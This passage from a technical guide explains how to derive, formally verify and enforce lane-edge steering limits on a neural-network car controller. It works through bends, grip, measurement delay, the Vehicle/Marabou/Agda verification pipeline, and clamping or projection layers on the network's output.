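The table also forces steering when none is needed. A car driving parallel to the edge and 0.20 m from it could continue like that indefinitely, but the table forces it to steer −0.44°. If the network would have kept the wheels straight, the forced steering lasts about 0.6 seconds, until the car is 0.40 m from the edge. By then the car is moving towards the far side of the lane at 0.66 m/s, faster than the maximum drift for which that side's table is valid.

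Adding the drift speed as a second key to the table removes the fault:

| Distance to edge | Outward limit, drift up to 0.1 m/s | Outward limit, drift 0.1–0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.85 m | +0.52° | +0.52° |
| 0.20–0.40 m | 0° | −0.44° |
| 0.10–0.20 m | 0° | −0.92° |
| Under 0.10 m | −1.20° until the car moves inwards | −1.20° |

A car parallel to the edge at 0.20 m can now go straight but can't steer closer. The barrier condition would permit over 3° outwards at 0.20 m and 0.1 m/s, because the car has almost no drift to stop. But at the full 1.20° the drift grows by 0.3 m/s in a tenth of a second, so a controller with any delay would be using the wrong column before it detected the change. A limit of 0° avoids this and still satisfies the condition at 0.10 m for drifts up to 0.19 m/s, which leaves some tolerance for error in the measured drift.

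The second key doubles the number of bands to justify and adds a border at 0.1 m/s where the steering can chatter. This border therefore needs hysteresis, like the borders in distance.

### Measurement error and delay

The calculation so far assumes that the car's measured position is exact and that the steering responds instantly. Suppose the measured position can be wrong by 0.10 m and the steering responds 0.1 seconds late, as in the earlier stopping example. These are example values, and a real project has to measure its own. At 0.5 m/s, the car moves another 0.05 m toward the edge during the delay, so it may be 0.15 m closer to the edge than measured when the steering takes effect.

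Adding 0.15 m to each distance border in the table accounts for this. The borders move from 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 m to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25 m of measured distance, and the steering limits stay the same. A car measured at 0.55 m from the edge is then still at least 0.40 m away when its wheels turn.

In the original table, a car drifting at more than 0.1 m/s could be up to 0.45 m from the middle of the lane before the table forced a correction. The shift reduces this to 0.30 m. With the 0.668 m of room that Ghalan and colleagues calculated for their Tesla, the same shift would leave 0.12 m, and the limit would interfere with ordinary driving. Better position sensing would help more here than any adjustment of α.

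Delay also lets the drift grow. At +0.52° of steering, drift increases by 0.13 m/s in 0.1 seconds, so the cap must act at 0.37 m/s to keep drift within 0.5 m/s. Heading error lowers this threshold further, and its effect grows with speed. At 20 m/s, an error of 0.2° changes the calculated drift by 0.07 m/s, which lowers the threshold to 0.30 m/s.

The software's update rate has a smaller effect. Cavorsi and colleagues calculated that holding each command for a time step t increases the stopping distance by ½wt, where w is the drift speed. At a drift of 0.5 m/s, this adds 2.5 cm with ten updates a second and 2.5 mm with a hundred, the rate they simulated.

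### Steering rate

The wheels also take time to turn. Assuming they turn at 5° per second, they take 0.19 seconds to go from +0.52° to −0.44°. A car that crosses the border between those tiers at 0.5 m/s drifts about 0.11 m in that time. It is still drifting at slightly over 0.5 m/s by then, because the wheels pointed outwards for the first half of that time.

The designer can start each tier about 0.1 m earlier still, but the shift for measurement and delay leaves little room for this. A continuous limit works better than steps. For a fixed drift, the barrier condition makes the limit a straight line in d, which falls by 4.8° per metre at 0.5 m/s. The steps in the tier table stay below this line. If the controller follows the line instead, the limit for a car drifting at 0.5 m/s changes by 2.4° per second, about half the steering's maximum rate.

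A continuous limit must still allow time for the initial steering movement. If a fault or a gust puts the car straight into a lower tier with its wheels turned outwards, the steering takes the same time to reach the correction whatever the shape of the limit. The designer should calculate the worst case, which is a movement from the largest permitted outward angle to the full correction. In the example, this movement is 1.72° and takes 0.34 seconds.

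### Bends

Zero steering keeps the car parallel to the lane on a straight road, but on a bend of radius R the car has to steer by L/R to follow the road. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) accounts for this by measuring lateral position and heading relative to the nearest point on the path, and by requiring the car to match the road's rate of turn, which is speed times curvature. The barrier condition then applies to the car's acceleration relative to the lane, and every limit in the table shifts by L/R.

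For a 500 m bend, the shift is 0.32°, and following the road takes 0.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration. If the nearer edge is on the outside of the bend, the car must steer away from it to stay parallel, so the limits become +0.20°, −0.76°, −1.24° and −1.52°. If the nearer edge is on the inside, the limits shift equally in the other direction. The inward limit must move too, or the last tier on the outside would require more steering than the band permits.

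If the designer does not shift the bands for the bend, the car runs wide. On the outside of the 500 m bend, −0.44° provides 1.1 m/s², but following the road takes 0.8 m/s², leaving only 0.3 m/s² to stop the drift. Stopping a drift of 0.5 m/s then takes 0.42 m instead of 0.11 m. On the inside, the same −0.44° pushes the car away from the edge with 1.9 m/s², which passengers would notice. In test logs, this fault appears as interventions that cluster in bends, too weak on the outside and too strong on the inside. At a radius of 133 m, following the bend takes the whole 1.20° and leaves nothing for correction.

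Learned and conventional controllers can also hold a car at a steady offset from its intended path. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes an earlier lane-keeping algorithm that did this on curved roads because it did not correct steady errors. The new version treats the curvature as a disturbance and compensates for it. A steady offset of 0.2 m would use up nearly a quarter of the example car's room, even without any other errors.

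The car's estimate of road curvature may be inaccurate, especially at the start of a bend. Xu and colleagues designed a margin for their lane-keeping system that holds for every road curvature and speed within set ranges. In the worked example, a designer who can't measure curvature could always assume a 500 m bend in the worse direction. This reserves 0.8 m/s² of the 3 m/s² authority, so the correction has to start earlier, even on straight roads.

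### Understeer

Real tyres slip sideways a little whenever they produce a lateral force. In most cars this makes the car turn less than the bicycle model predicts, which engineers call understeer. A common correction adds a term to the wheelbase:

lateral acceleration = v² × δ / (L + Kv²)

where K describes how much the car understeers. The simulated car in Ames and colleagues' study has a mass of 1,650 kg and a wheelbase of 2.7 m, and its tyre data imply a K of about 0.00044 in SI units. At 20 m/s that car turns about 6% less than the bicycle model predicts, and at 27.7 m/s, the speed of their simulation, about 11% less.

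If the example car behaved the same way at 20 m/s, its full correction of 1.20° would give 2.8 m/s² instead of 3, and it would need 1.28° to reach 3 m/s². The stopping distance from 0.5 m/s would grow by only 3 mm. At this speed, position error matters far more than understeer. An engineer can recognise understeer in the data because every correction falls short by a similar percentage, and the shortfall grows with speed.

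Crosswinds and sloping roads also push the car off its predicted path. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied what barrier conditions still guarantee when the real dynamics differ from the model. When h is negative, −αh is positive, so the condition requires the margin to recover, and a limited disturbance can push h only a limited way below zero. This works only if the car has spare steering authority. The last tier already uses all of A, so the designer needs to keep some in reserve. If a crosswind pushes the example car outwards at 0.3 m/s², only 2.7 m/s² remains for the correction, and stopping from 0.5 m/s takes 4.6 cm instead of 4.2 cm.

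### Grip

The authority A must stay below μg, roughly the maximum acceleration the tyres can deliver. An authority of 3 m/s² needs a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.31, or 0.61 for the bicycle model to stay reliable. A dry road easily provides that. On ice, where the tyres can deliver only about 2 m/s², the −0.92° in the third tier requires more grip than is available. The front tyres slide, and the car goes straighter than its wheels point. This differs from understeer in the data because turning the wheels further produces no extra acceleration.

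If the designer recalculates the table with a smaller A of 1.5 m/s², the car starts to correct earlier but more gently. The stopping distance from 0.5 m/s doubles to 0.083 m, and the largest correction falls to 0.60°. The outward limit at 0.40 m drops from +0.52° to +0.16°, and the limit reaches zero at 0.33 m from the edge instead of 0.29 m.

Braking uses the same grip as steering. If a tyre can produce a total acceleration of μg in any direction, braking at b leaves √((μg)² − b²) for steering. On a road with μ = 0.5, a car braking at 4 m/s² has 2.8 m/s² left, which is less than the authority in the example. A table that is correct at constant speed can therefore fail in an emergency stop. *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of constraint to each tyre separately. On a bend, the tyres must also supply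 v²/R to follow the curve before they can supply any correction.

Choosing A from current conditions is an established idea. *Steering Command Limiting For Safe Autonomous Automobile Operation*, a Qualcomm patent application (Mellinger, Van Schoyck and Turpin, 2020), caps the steering-wheel angle based on the car's speed and maximum lateral acceleration, and allows for the condition of the vehicle, the weather and the road. The cap doesn't depend on lane position, so it would complement a lane-edge limit but couldn't replace it. It also depends on an accurate estimate of grip. If the estimate is too high on a patch of ice, the calculation will rely on corrections the car can't make.

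### Changing speed

The steering angles in the table are valid only at 20 m/s. The lateral accelerations behind them are valid at any speed, and the designer can convert them with δ = aL/v²:

| Lateral acceleration | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.3 m/s² | +2.1° | +0.52° | +0.23° |
| −1.1 m/s² | −1.8° | −0.44° | −0.20° |
| −2.3 m/s² | −3.7° | −0.92° | −0.41° |
| −3.0 m/s² | −4.8° | −1.20° | −0.53° |

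If a car used the steering angles for 20 m/s while travelling at 30 m/s, its full correction would produce a lateral acceleration of 6.75 m/s², a violent swerve. At 10 m/s, the same angle would produce only 0.75 m/s², and the car would take 0.17 m to stop a drift of 0.5 m/s instead of 0.04 m. The fault therefore causes harsh corrections at high speed and late, weak ones at low speed.

The heading limit also changes with speed. A drift of 0.5 m/s corresponds to a heading of 1.4° at 20 m/s but just under 1° at 30 m/s. A rule written in terms of heading therefore needs adjusting for speed, unlike one written in terms of w.

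The simplest solution is to store the table as lateral accelerations and convert them to steering angles at the current speed. If each range of speeds has fixed angles instead, the outward limit has to be safe at the highest speed, where each degree of steering produces the most lateral acceleration, but a forced correction has to be strong enough at the lowest. For a range from 15 to 20 m/s, a full correction of 3 m/s² needs 2.1° at 15 m/s, but the same angle gives 5.3 m/s² at 20 m/s. If the inward limit stays at 1.20°, the last tier requires an angle outside the band.

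Speeding up or slowing down also changes the drift directly, since w = v sin ψ, but the effect is small. A car pointing 1.4° outwards that accelerates at 3 m/s² gains outward speed at 0.075 m/s². Errors in the speed signal matter more, because the angle depends on the square of the speed. A reading that is 5% too low makes the calculated angle 11% too large.

A speed signal can also fail completely without anyone noticing. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) reports such a case on a robot with car-like steering. The robot's steering law divides the correction for lateral error by the speed, so that the robot steers more gently when it moves faster, and treats any speed below 0.1 m/s as 0.1 m/s. The surrounding software passed the law a speed of zero in every cycle, so its gain stayed at 8 per metre however fast the robot drove. At 0.4 m/s, the gain should have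 been 2 per metre.

The same fault would be worse in a steering limit, because aL/v² grows without bound as the speed reading approaches zero. The calculated outward limit then becomes too wide to restrict the steering, and the forced corrections become far too large. The software should therefore compare the speed signal with another source, such as the individual wheel speeds, and use a conservative band when they disagree.

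## Writing the limits as a specification a tool can check

To check the limits with a verification tool, the designer has to rewrite the tier table as a specification, a set of statements that the tool can prove or refute. The specification has to include details the table leaves out, such as the speed the limits apply to and which band applies at exactly 0.40 m, because the tool can't fill them in as an engineer can.

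### From a table row to a formal statement

The row for 0.20–0.40 m and a drift of 0.1–0.5 m/s becomes

for every state with 0.20 ≤ d ≤ 0.40 and 0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.5: −1.20 ≤ N(state) ≤ −0.44

where N(state) is the network's steering angle in degrees. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, present a language of the same name for writing such statements. In Vehicle, the row would look roughly like this:

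```
inTier x = 0.20 <= x ! distance <= 0.40 and 0.1 <= x ! drift <= 0.5
inBand x = -1.20 <= steer x ! angle <= -0.44

@property
secondTier = forall x . inTier x => inBand x
```

Here x is the list of network inputs, "x ! distance" picks the distance from that list, and the arrow means "implies".

The "forall" makes this specification stronger than any test, because it covers every state in the tier. A test that sampled every centimetre and every 0.01 m/s of drift would check 861 states, but the network could still violate the limit between them.

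The statement also needs a range for every other input. If the network takes the road's curvature as an input and the statement fixes it at zero, the proof covers only straight roads. Speed needs a range too, because no car holds exactly 20 m/s. For 19–21 m/s, the limit of −0.44° must become −0.49°, since a slower car must steer more for the same correction.

Vehicle passes its statements to Marabou, a solver for neural networks that accepts only linear constraints. The barrier condition is not linear, because it multiplies drift by acceleration and contains the square of the drift. A table of constant bands avoids the problem. So does a straight line calculated for the largest drift:

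−1.20 ≤ N(state) ≤ 4.8d − 1.40

This line gives the same limits as the table at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 m, and it's safe for every drift from 0 to 0.5 m/s.

If the network takes heading and speed instead of drift, the tier's boundaries are no longer linear in the inputs, because drift is w = v sin ψ. The designer can enclose the tier in a box of speeds and headings. For speeds of 19–21 m/s and drifts of 0.1–0.5 m/s, the box spans headings from 0.27° to 1.51°. Making the box larger than this makes the requirement stricter than necessary, but if it doesn't cover the whole tier, some states go unchecked.

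### Covering every state

Each statement constrains the network only inside its own tier. If a typo makes the outermost tier start at 0.45 m instead of 0.40 m, the tool may still prove every statement, even for a network that steers 10° outwards at 0.42 m.

Copying the table literally creates gaps as well. If the last row becomes 0 ≤ d < 0.10, a car already 1 cm over the line has no steering limit. The columns stop at a drift of 0.5 m/s, so the rule that forbids outward steering above that drift has to be stated separately.

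The designer can check for gaps without the network by using a solver to find a state in the car's operating range that no tier covers. For the current table, the solver could return any state with a drift of 0.6 m/s.

A second check confirms that each tier contains at least one state. If the engineer swaps two numbers and writes 0.40 ≤ d ≤ 0.20, the tier contains no states, so the statement about it is vacuously true of every network. Without this check, the tool would report that result the same way as a real proof.

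If a border has hysteresis, the specification needs a separate statement for each stored mode, because either of two bands may apply at the same distance. A network that doesn't receive the mode as an input has to satisfy the stricter band in both modes.

### Borders between tiers

The tier table doesn't show which band applies at exactly 0.40 m. The worked example assigns that distance to the tier further from the edge, but for most networks the choice makes no difference. A standard network is a continuous function, so a tiny change in its inputs changes its output only slightly. If it must steer −0.44° or further inwards at every distance just below 0.40 m, it must also do so at 0.40 m. As the distance shrinks, the network must therefore stop steering outwards before it reaches 0.40 m, even though the tier further from the edge permits outward steering.

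Neighbouring bands must therefore overlap, or no continuous network can satisfy both. The bands in the example overlap because they all include −1.20°. In the last tier, however, −1.20° is the only permitted angle, and a trained network is unlikely to output exactly that value across a whole region. The designer can widen the last tier's band slightly, to −1.30° to −1.20°, or leave that tier to the code that enforces the limits.

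Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give a worked example of a shared border in a medical device. They verify a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin and must keep the concentration in the patient's blood from exceeding 30 units. The specification in the appendix has two tiers, which meet at 99% of that limit. Below the border, the dose must keep the predicted peak under 30, and above it, the dose must be less than 0.001. At the border, the lower tier alone would permit a dose of about 7.2, but both rules apply, so the network has to reduce its doses before the concentration gets there.

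The tiers probably exist because of how solvers treat strict inequalities. To prove that an output stays below a limit, a solver searches for an output at or above the limit. To prove that an output is at most the limit, the solver has to search for one strictly above it, and the researchers report that Marabou's limitations with this kind of search forced them to adapt the specification. But a patient who is already at 30 cannot be "strictly below 30", so that patient needs a separate rule.

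The adapted rule isn't quite equivalent to the original. At a concentration of exactly 30, it permits a dose just under 0.001, which would raise the predicted peak to about 30.00004. That excess is medically unimportant, but it means the rule alone isn't enough to prove that the concentration never exceeds 30. A designer of steering limits can avoid the problem by proving a slightly tighter limit than the car needs, such as −0.45° instead of −0.44°.

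### From metres and degrees to network inputs

Networks tend to learn better when their inputs have small, similar ranges, so developers rescale them. If the example network receives the distance divided by 0.85 m, the tier from 0.20 to 0.40 m becomes 0.235 to 0.471. An engineer who gives the solver 0.20 and 0.40 instead gets a proof about cars between 0.17 and 0.34 m from the edge. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover cars between 0.34 and 0.40 m from the edge.

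The limits must also use the same units as the network's output. Suppose the network outputs radians and the engineer enters the outward limit of +0.52° as 0.52. That is about 30°, so a network that steers 10° outwards would pass. The same mistake with −0.44° would require at least 25° of inward steering, so the proof would fail and the engineer would look for the reason. Mistakes that loosen a limit are more dangerous than mistakes that tighten it, because a successful proof gives the engineer no reason to look for them. The engineer can check for such mistakes by running the specification on a deliberately bad controller, such as one that always steers 5° outwards, and confirming that the tool rejects it.

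Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting a proof about the car, which uses metres, to a proof about the network, which uses rescaled numbers. Engineers usually write the specification separately for the training software, the solver and the theorem prover, then judge informally whether the three versions agree. In Vehicle they write it once, in physical units and with the rescaling included, and a compiler produces the other versions, including a loss function for training.

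### A car in a cross-wind

The main example for Vehicle is a car on a straight road 6 units wide, with its edges at +3 and −3. A cross-wind pushes the car sideways, and a sensor measures its position imperfectly. In each time step, as Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, sets out, the model updates four quantities:

wind = old wind + shift

position = old position + old velocity + wind

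reading = position + sensor error

velocity = old velocity + u

The wind shifts by at most 1 per step, and the sensor errs by at most 0.25. Velocity here means sideways velocity, and u is the network's output. The network calculates u from the current reading x and the previous reading x_prev. Its specification is

−1.25 < u + 2x − x_prev < 1.25, whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25

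The range of readings extends beyond the road because a car at the edge, at 3, can produce a reading of 3.25.

The expression 2x − x_prev equals x + (x − x_prev), which is where the next reading would be if the car moved as far as it did in the last step. The network has to choose a u that brings this predicted reading to within 1.25 of the centre. The permitted band therefore depends on both position and drift, like the tier table with its second key:

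| Previous reading | Current reading | Permitted u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.25 to +1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −2.25 to +0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | −3.25 to −0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | −4.25 to −1.75 |
| 1 | 2 | −4.25 to −1.75 |
| 3 | 2 | −2.25 to +0.25 |

When the two readings are equal, u must lie between −x − 1.25 and −x + 1.25, so the network has to push the car back towards the centre of the road once x exceeds 1.25. When the readings differ, the limits also depend on which way the car is moving. A car that has just moved from 1 to 2 needs a push of at least 1.75, but one returning from 3 to 2 needs none.

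### Where 1.25 comes from

The sum position + velocity + wind gives the car's next position if the wind doesn't change. The last move equals old velocity + wind, so the sum can be rewritten as

u + 2 × position − previous position

The network receives readings instead of positions. Replacing each position with its reading minus the sensor error gives

(u + 2x − x_prev) − 2 × current error + previous error

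The specification keeps the absolute value of the bracketed expression under 1.25. The current error adds at most 0.50 and the previous error at most 0.25, so the total stays under 2. One more wind shift adds at most 1, so the next position stays under 3, which is the road edge.

A worst case uses up this entire allowance. Suppose the car has been at 1 for two steps, but the sensor gave 1.25 and then 0.75. These readings indicate that the car is moving inwards, and 2x − x_prev is only 0.25, so the network may output a u of almost 1. The car was actually holding its position, so it moves outwards by almost 1. The wind shift adds another 1, and the car ends the step just inside the edge.

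By induction, these bounds hold for any number of steps. The car starts in the middle with no wind and no velocity, so the sum is zero. If the sum is under 2 after a given step, the car is still on the road after the next, and its reading is within ±3.25. The specification therefore applies again and keeps the new sum under 2. The wind and the velocity can each grow without limit, as long as they offset each other.

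The same derivation works for other numbers and gives a band whose half-width is half the road's width, minus the wind shift, minus three times the sensor error. If the sensor error doubled to 0.5, the half-width would fall from 1.25 to 0.5, and the range of readings would have to grow to ±3.5. An engineer who forgot to extend the range could still prove that the network's output stays within the band, but the induction would fail because the car could produce readings that the specification doesn't cover.

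Boyer, Green and Moore published the original problem in 1990, with a hand-written controller, whole-number quantities and exact position measurements. Imandra, a company that makes a theorem prover, has published a version of their proof. This version lists 13 good states, each pairing a position with a value of wind plus velocity, and proves that one step from any of them leads to another. In all 13, the sum of position, velocity and wind is between −2 and 2, much like the sum in the newer proof. The company also tried a flawed controller, and the prover found three wind shifts in a row that push the car off course.

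Unlike the network's specification, the original proof guarantees that if the wind stays constant for four steps, the car returns to the centre and remains there. With two readings of 1.2, the specification's band includes a u of zero, so the car could stay 1.2 units off centre indefinitely.

### Three lemmas and two queries

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues split the safety proof into three lemmas, and a different tool handles each:

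- The system lemma: any controller that keeps u in its band keeps the car on the road. The researchers proved this by induction in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, in which a person writes the proof and the software checks every step.
- The link lemma: any network that meets certain conditions in rescaled units keeps u in its band. Vehicle's compiler derives those conditions from the specification.
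- The network lemma: the trained network meets the conditions. Marabou checks this.

The network in the example has three layers, and its inputs are readings rescaled from between −4 and 4 to between 0 and 1. A reading x becomes x0 = (x + 4)/8, and the previous reading becomes x1 in the same way. The output y0 is u itself, without rescaling. The limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and u + 2x − x_prev becomes y0 + 16x0 − 8x1 − 4. The compiler then writes two queries, one for each way of leaving the band:

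| | Condition that Marabou tries to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Query 1, u too low | 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75 |
| Query 2, u too high | −16x0 + 8x1 − y0 ≤ −5.25 |

In both queries, x0 and x1 must lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The network obeys its band if Marabou can't find inputs that satisfy either query. The original 1.25 doesn't appear in the queries, so an engineer who wrote them by hand could easily miss a mistake. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into physical units.

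The band moves with the readings, so each query combines inputs and outputs in one inequality. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) therefore chose Marabou in *Vehicle*, an earlier version of the work. At the time, solvers based on interval arithmetic could only check fixed output ranges for regions of inputs. Such solvers suit the tier table, where each band is constant.

### Combining the results in Agda

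Vehicle's tutorial *Exporting to Agda* shows how to combine the results with two commands. The first runs Marabou and saves the outcome. The second writes the specification to an Agda file, which names the network as a function but does not define it. The system proof imports this file and uses the verified band as a fact.

Leaving out the network's contents matters because theorem provers struggle to represent even small networks. The 2022 version of the work verified a car network with over 20,000 nodes, while recent proofs in another theorem prover had used networks of 10 or 20. The paper acknowledges that this was far more than the problem required. A controller that calculates u = x_prev − 2x would satisfy the specification exactly.

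The saved outcome includes a hash of the network file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Retraining the network changes the hash, and Agda then rejects the proof until Marabou has checked the new version. The 2026 work repeats the car proof in three more theorem provers, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, but only the Agda and Rocq versions check the saved outcome. Users of Isabelle/HOL and Imandra have to make sure themselves that the network they install is the verified one.

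The combined proof relies on the export being correct. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues proved that Vehicle correctly translates specifications into solver queries and loss functions, but they did not prove this for the export to theorem provers. According to the 2026 work, the risk of a mismatch is low because the language is so small.

The paper's appendix appears to contain a mismatch. The Agda file rescales a reading as (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file, as printed, has x + 4/8, which equals x + 0.5. Under the Rocq formula, the network would receive values between −2.75 and 3.75, while Marabou checked only values between 0.09375 and 0.90625. This may be a printing error, but Rocq could not detect the mismatch if it were real, because it treats the network as an unknown function and accepts the statement about it as an axiom.

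Rounding is another weakness, because the specification assumes exact real numbers while a deployed network calculates with limited precision. An output proved to be just inside the limit could therefore fall just outside it in the car. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues describe this as an open problem that can also affect the solvers.

### What the cross-wind model leaves out

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call their car example a toy scenario, chosen because it fits in a paper. A real car has more complicated dynamics, and its controller also has to reach waypoints and avoid obstacles. Their model leaves out heading, forward speed and tyres. The network changes the sideways velocity directly, whereas a real controller turns the wheels, which changes the car's heading and drift.

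The model also puts no limit on u. If the reading jumps from −3.25 to 3.25 in one step, the specification requires u to be below −8.5, even if the steering cannot produce it. The worked example, by contrast, limits the correction to 3 m/s², so a designer who adapts this proof to a real car has to show that every required correction is within that limit.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed limits for wind and sensor error. If the wind shifts by 1.5 in one step, the car can end up 3.5 units from the centre, where its reading may be outside the specified range and the network may steer either way. A designer could extend the range so that the network must also steer back from beyond the edge, but that wouldn't restore the proof that the car never leaves the road.

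## Enforcing the limits on the network's output

Engineers can enforce a steering limit even when they can't prove that the network obeys it. However large the network is, code between it and the steering can check every command and either clamp any that falls outside the band or use an optimiser to project it onto the permitted set. Engineers can also build the limit into the network's last layer, or have a monitor hand the steering over to a simpler controller.

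Suppose the example car is 0.20–0.40 m from the edge and drifting outwards at 0.1–0.5 m/s. The band table permits −1.20° to −0.44°, but the network outputs +0.80°.

### Clamping and rescaling

A clamp replaces the command with the nearest value in the band:

applied angle = min(−0.44, max(−1.20, network's angle))

Here this gives −0.44°. The calculation takes two comparisons, and the result lies in the band for any number the network outputs. However, an arithmetic error inside the network, for example, can produce an output that isn't a valid number. Every comparison with such a value is false, so some implementations pass it through, and the code has to test for it separately.

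The code for a clamp is short enough for an engineer to review completely and to run on a separate processor. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, also checks commands in code outside its driving network. However, the clamp guarantees only that the command stays within the limits. Keeping the car in its lane still depends on the measured state and the limits in the table being correct, and on the steering motor following the command.

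Linear rescaling maps the network's whole output range onto the band instead. If the network can output anything within ±1.20°, the formula for this tier is

applied angle = −1.20 + (network's angle + 1.20) × 0.76/2.40

and +0.80° becomes −0.57°.

| Network's output | After the clamp | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| +0.80° | −0.44° | −0.57° |
| 0° | −0.44° | −0.82° |
| −0.60° | −0.60° | −1.01° |
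| −0.80° | −0.80° | −1.07° |
| −1.20° | −1.20° | −1.20° |

The clamp does not change permitted commands, but rescaling compresses a 2.40° range into a band 0.76° wide, which changes every permitted command except −1.20°, the endpoint that the range and the band share. Rescaling also makes the steering less responsive, since a 1° change in the network's output now moves the wheels by only 0.32°.

In the outermost tier, where the band is −1.20° to +0.52°, rescaling turns an output of 0° into −0.34°. A car near the middle of the lane would steer away from the nearer edge at about 0.9 m/s² even when the network's output was 0°. Once the car crossed the middle, the other edge would be nearer and the steering would reverse direction. A network trained with the rescaling in place could learn to output +0.47° to go straight, but one trained without it would make the car weave.

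Rescaling does have one advantage over the clamp. It still maps different outputs to different angles, while the clamp turns every output above −0.44° into the same command.

### Projection for several commands

A clamp handles one command at a time. If a limit ties several commands together, projection finds the permitted combination closest to what the network output. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, write this as a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

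minimise ½ Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − nᵢ)², subject to Σ aᵢuᵢ ≥ b and a minimum and maximum for each uᵢ

Here nᵢ is the network's value for command i, uᵢ is the applied value and wᵢ is the penalty for changing the command. The number aᵢ is the command's effect on safety, and b is the total effect that the barrier condition requires.

Suppose the example car can also turn by braking only the wheels on the side away from the edge, and that full one-sided braking adds 0.5 m/s² of inward acceleration. The limit requires 1.1 m/s² inwards. The network's +0.80° produces 2.0 m/s² outwards, so the shortfall is 3.1 m/s². If a one-degree change in steering and full one-sided braking are penalised equally, the solution is −0.39° of steering and 24% braking. The steering correction is smaller than the clamp's because the brakes make up the rest of the shortfall.

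Autenrieb and colleagues find such a solution by moving every command in the direction that helps satisfy the constraint, in proportion to aᵢ/wᵢ, until the constraint holds. A command that reaches its own limit stays there, and the others move further to compensate. If the network's commands start within their limits, the procedure takes at most as many passes as there are commands.

General-purpose solvers instead repeat their calculation until the answer stops changing, so it is hard to predict how long they will take. On random problems with 32 commands, the new methods took a median of under 0.06 milliseconds, compared with about 0.5 milliseconds for two standard solvers. One of the standard solvers also failed on seven of the 1,920 solvable problems. In all seven, the required correction was close to the actuators' limit, which is when a failure would be most serious for a driving controller.

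Projection gets harder as the number of constraints grows. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, warn that a large quadratic programme can be computationally burdensome to solve in real time, and that its solution can change abruptly between neighbouring states. They propose a smooth alternative and train a neural network to approximate it quickly, but the approximation can violate the constraints unless another mechanism enforces them.

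### Output layers that stay within the limits

A designer can also build the band into the network, so that no set of weights can produce a forbidden value. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, developed a network of this kind, ConstraintNet, at the carmaker Porsche and a German research centre. It handles any permitted set that is a convex polytope, such as an interval, a triangle or a pyramid. The last layer calculates a weighted average of the set's corners, or vertices, v₁ to v_M:

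output = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p_M v_M, where pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The earlier layers produce the numbers zᵢ. The weights pᵢ are always positive and add up to 1, so the weighted average always lies inside the polytope.

The two ends of a steering band are its vertices. With equal weights, the example network would output −0.82°, the middle of the band. With weights of 1/6 and 5/6, it would output −0.57°, the same output as rescaling gives. When the ends differ, the output can approach them but not reach them, because no weight reaches 1. If z₂ exceeds z₁ by 5, the output is −0.445°. In the last tier, both ends are −1.20°, so the output is exactly −1.20°.

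ConstraintNet also receives the band as an input, so it can learn to output the same angle under different bands. This would avoid the distortion that rescaling causes, but the only guarantee is that the angle stays within the band.

Brosowsky and colleagues describe how to use the method in a follow-object controller, the part of adaptive cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. The network takes in the car's own speed and the distance, relative speed and relative acceleration of the car ahead. It outputs an acceleration between a_min and a_max, which the software recalculates at every step:

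- a_max is the largest acceleration from which the car could still brake without getting too close, given limits on deceleration and on how suddenly it may brake. The calculation assumes that the car ahead keeps its current acceleration.
- a_min is the strongest braking that the ISO standard for adaptive cruise control allows at the current speed.

The paper reports no driving results for this controller. Its safety would depend heavily on the assumption behind a_max, because the calculated value is too high if the car ahead suddenly brakes harder.

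Action mapping also converts a network's unrestricted output into a permitted command. *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Sun, 2024) uses it to keep a simulated racing car within the grip of its tyres. The network outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for throttle or brake and one for how fast to turn the steering. The permitted combinations of commands depend on the car's speed and current steering angle.

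In theory, action mapping needs a continuous one-to-one match between the network's outputs and the permitted commands, like rescaling in two dimensions. The researchers could not find a formula for this, so they sampled the boundary of the permitted commands numerically. They divided speed, steering angle and the direction of the command into 200 values each. For every combination, they lengthened the command in a vehicle model until the car exceeded its grip, and stored the greatest permitted length.

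While driving, the software looks up the maximum command length in a table, interpolating between the stored values, and shortens any command that is too long without changing its direction. Permitted commands pass through unchanged, so the numerical version behaves more like clamping than rescaling. This process took less than 0.2 milliseconds per step. The table has 8 million entries, which would take up 32 MB at four bytes each.

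The mapping prevented every grip violation during training. An average of 252 episodes ended in a violation when training used only a penalty, and 123 did with a layer that used a learned linear model of the limit. But the simulator used the same vehicle model as the table, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that model is wrong.

Shortening a command also works only if zero is a safe command. In the example tier it isn't, so shortening +0.80° would never bring it into the band. The designer would have to shorten the command toward a permitted angle such as −0.82° instead, which would give −0.44°, the same result as the clamp.

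### A safety layer for ellipsoidal limits

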